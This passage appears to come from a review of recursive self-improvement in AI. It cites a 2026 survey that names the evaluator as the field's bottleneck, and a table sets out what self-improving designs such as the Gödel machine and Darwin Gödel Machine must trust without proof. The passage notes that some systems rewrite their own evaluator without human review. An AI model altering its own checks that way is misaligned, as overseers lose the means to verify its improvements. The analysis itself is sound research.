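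The same dependence appears in recent work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and identifies the evaluator as the recurring bottleneck in the field. The survey found improvement most convincing where a formal proof checker or something similar supplies the score, and least convincing where a model judges its own work. In nearly all the papers, scoring is automatic but people audit the outcome. Systems that rewrite their own evaluator without human review are rare. A single person corrected the survey's automatic classification, so its categories are approximate.

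The evaluator is only one of the things that designers have to trust without proof.

| System | When it accepts a change | What its designers trust without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | It proves that switching now beats waiting | The axioms, and the first solver |
| Success-story algorithm | Rewards come faster than before the change | The reward signal, and the routine that undoes changes |
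| Darwin Gödel Machine | The new agent works and can still edit code; benchmark scores then affect how often it becomes a parent | The benchmark, and the frozen language model |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | A test confirms a gain within the error budget | The evaluator, and the similarity between test cases and later use |
| SEA | A gate certifies the change within the error budget | The frozen language model, the tests it writes, and the conjecture that the guarantees survive the loop |
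| Two-gate agent | Validation scores improve by a margin and capacity stays below a limit | The validation data, and the measure of capacity |
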